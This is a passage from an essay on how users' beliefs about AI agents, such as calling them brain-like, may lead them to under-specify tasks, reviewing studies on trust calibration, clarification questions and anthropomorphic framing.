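A model that can do more tasks can still make more mistakes in use if its successes lead people to give it tasks it can't do. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do all three and gives it all three, so it makes more mistakes than the first.

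Vafa and colleagues compared eight real models by scoring how well people's predicted beliefs fitted each model's answers. If b is the person's belief that the model will be right, a right answer scores b and a wrong one scores α(1 − b), so a higher α makes wrong answers matter more. They rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. With α at 1, which suits someone who delegates anything the model is more likely than not to get right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With α at 99, which suits someone who delegates only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379. The best model scored only 0.392 at that level, so it is safer to conclude that GPT-4 lost its advantage than that it was worse.

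GPT-4 is now very old, and the participants judged unnamed, hypothetical models. But the underlying problem persists in newer models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, leading models from 2026 sometimes failed one of four closely related questions. An agent that explains a contract clause well may lack information about which draft of the contract matters.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers that when a model answers like a person, they may assume it has the other abilities a person giving that answer would have. For instance, a model that defines "metaphor" correctly may fail to recognise one. An expert who knows about this problem can test for it, but most users have no reason to.

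### Confidence in the answers themselves

Seeing the agent's explanation does not necessarily help. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

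When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models therefore had information about their own mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, though the researchers chose many questions on which the models' confidence was low. Most participants knew little about the subjects, whereas the owner of a folder knows much more about what belongs in it. Even so, a long, fluent account of how the agent tidied the folder is not evidence that it kept the right files.

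### How rarely models checked

When two people talk, they keep checking that they understand each other by asking what the other meant, following up or saying "I see". Linguists call this grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which people were teaching, giving emotional support or asking for donations, and had GPT-3.5 write replies at the points where those people had replied. Its replies were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain these checks. In tests on other models, training on people's preferences between responses made such checks rarer.

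*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in logs of real conversations with chatbots. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified in 6% of theirs and corrected a misunderstanding in 18%. People playing the assistant in another set of conversations asked just as rarely, so the 2% rate isn't necessarily too low. But their users corrected them in only 3% of turns. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but the chatbots seem to have needed to ask more often than the human assistants did.

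The researchers then built a test from 1,740 real opening messages, only some of which called for a question from the model. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choices. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the other cases. LHAW found that newer models can do much better, at least when they have a tool for asking questions.

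A colleague who starts work without asking questions usually thinks the request was clear. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research in which non-experts brought expectations from human conversation to their prompts, so users may assume the same of an agent that asks nothing. If the agent guesses when a request is unclear, the lack of questions doesn't show that it understood.

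### A better model and a shorter request

Suppose the user has ten requirements for the tidied folder, and the agent always meets the ones the user states. If the user states s of them and the agent meets a share f of the rest, the expected number it meets is

s + f(10 − s).

Suppose a task has ten requirements. If a user states eight and the agent fills in 70% of the rest, the agent meets 8 + 1.4 = 9.4 requirements on average. Suppose a more brain-like agent fills in 80%, but the user has heard that it thinks like a person and states only five. That agent meets 5 + 4 = 9.0 on average, so the user gets a worse result even though the agent is better at filling in what was left out.

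| Agent fills in | User states | Expected requirements met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 9.4 | 49% |
| 80% | 8 | 9.6 | 64% |
| 80% | 7 | 9.4 | 51% |
| 80% | 5 | 9.0 | 33% |

(The last column assumes that the agent's successes on unstated requirements are independent.)

With the improvement, the user can leave out one more requirement without getting a worse result on average. If they leave out three more, the average result is worse than it was before the improvement. The chance of a perfect result falls even faster, which matters if the one missed requirement leaves the pricing note on the client's screen.

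Which requirements the user leaves out can matter more than how many. Suppose the user leaves out three extra requirements that the agent would always meet anyway, such as keeping the files readable, and the agent still meets the original two 80% of the time. The expected result is then 9.6. If the three are instead facts about this project that the agent can't find, the expected result drops to 6.6. A user who knows which gaps the agent fills well can safely write less, but one who only has a general sense that the agent understands them can't tell these cases apart.

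These numbers are invented, and no study described here measures how many requirements people leave out when they expect a model to understand them. But the example shows that a test using the same prompts for both models would detect only the rise from 70% to 80%.

### When a model seems human

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people instruct a model differently when told it is brain-like. The closest evidence comes from *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (2025), in which designers worked with an AI that could see their canvas in one condition but not in the other. Once they were used to an AI that could see it, they tended to give less context. One explained, "If AI could see the canvas, there's no need to provide context." Some replaced explicit instructions with remarks such as "That makes sense!" The AI did have the context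 they left out, so saying less was often reasonable. The study shows that people adjust what they say to what they think the AI knows, but not that they assume it knows too much.

Research on language suggests the same. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025) cites evidence that people may work harder to take a speech agent's perspective when it seems less capable. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes three experiments by Dunn and Cai in which people typed descriptions for a partner they believed to be either a computer or a person. In one experiment, they gave the computer more redundant detail, such as "the blue square" when there was only one square. In all three, they copied their partner's habits about equally for both kinds of partner. A terse agent might therefore get terser instructions, whether it seems human or mechanical.

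How developers and journalists describe a model could also change what users expect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Among 470 participants, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions or remembering things. A follow-up with 604 people replicated this and also found that those who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

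Changing only the wording seems to do much less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people one of two versions of a text about AI, several pages long. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no immediate effect on opinions about questions such as who is responsible for harm or whether people might lose control of AI. A separate text warning of AI's dangers did change opinions, so the method could detect a shift. With 815 participants, the study is good evidence against a large immediate effect, although repeated exposure could still matter.

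Calling a model "brain-like" is probably more like the companion video than a change of wording, because it makes a claim about what the model is. But neither experiment measured the instructions people write.

A chatbot's human manner may not raise people's expectations of its competence either. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested chatbot designs on 2,400 people in several countries. Participants rated the most human-like design as more human-like than the least human-like one, but not as significantly more intelligent or competent. The effect on perceived human-likeness was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan.

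People can also notice when an apparently human partner does not share their context. In a game where partners had to agree on short descriptions, *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared human partners with two versions of GPT-5. Only 12% of participants thought the standard version was human, compared with 59% for a version prompted to be brief and use analogies, and 84% for real people. The prompt made GPT-5's turns shorter and more accurate, but participants still rated human partners higher on every question. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) likewise found that people were frustrated with AI partners in a similar task. Players in both games had many rounds to discover that they did not understand each other, whereas someone who delegates work on a folder may not discover a misunderstanding until the client opens it.

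A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give all participants the same agent and folder, and tell one group that the agent's internal activity resembles a human brain's. They would tell a second group only that the agent does well on instruction-following tests, because people may write less for any model that sounds capable. They would then count the requirements people state, the files they check and the requirements the agent meets. Repeating the experiment with a brain-tuned agent would show whether any real improvement in following instructions makes up for the requirements people leave out.

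### What could narrow the gap

The best evidence is for wording that conveys uncertainty. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied whether the explanations sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When they kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they didn't know enough to correct the model. But a user who reads "I'm not sure whether the March drafts are still needed" usually knows enough to correct it.

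The warnings can only be as good as the model's ability to detect its own mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates that cutting errors from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of the correct ones. If the same were true of an agent sorting 100 files, it would have to flag more than 60 of them to reduce the error rate among the rest to 5%. The user would then have to check most of the files, so the agent would do better to reserve its warnings for actions that are hard to undo.

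Restating the task before acting could help if the restatement is specific. In the chat logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied, the models often acknowledged a request, sometimes by repeating part of it, which the researchers say gives a false sense of understanding. If an agent says "I'll delete the nine drafts from March and leave the pricing note in the main folder," the user can see and correct two assumptions that "I'll tidy the folder before your call" would leave hidden. None of the studies here tested this kind of restatement. It seems promising because the user can compare the agent's plan with what they wanted, instead of having to judge how clear their own words were.

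Asking questions selectively also helps. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict which opening messages would lead to problems, and used its predictions to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should ask a question or follow up. This raised Llama's score on their test to 54%, more than double the average for unmodified models. Developers can also train models to ask questions.

Another approach uses a model's representations to correct people's expectations. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who wrote instructions for a chatbot overestimated the desirable traits those instructions would produce and underestimated the undesirable ones. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) showed people a display of a model's internal activity during a conversation, which made them better at anticipating and judging its behaviour. People without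 the display became more confident but no more accurate. To correct expectations this way, the model's activity has to predict what the model will do, but it doesn't need to resemble a brain's.

Just reminding people that they are using a machine is less precise. *CompanionSim* (2026) found that chatbots saying they were AIs made people like them and trust their competence less. Lower trust helps only where people trusted the chatbot too much, and users cannot learn from a general disclaimer which files to check.

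Users can also change how they write requests. Keysar advises people to assume that their words are much less clear than they seem. A user could apply this by rereading the request as if a stranger had sent it, which would put them closer to the position of the people who judged Keysar and Henly's recordings accurately. It is uncertain whether such reminders work. Savitsky and colleagues left open whether reminding friends of their differences would make them more careful, and the same question applies to someone writing to an agent that seems to think as they do.
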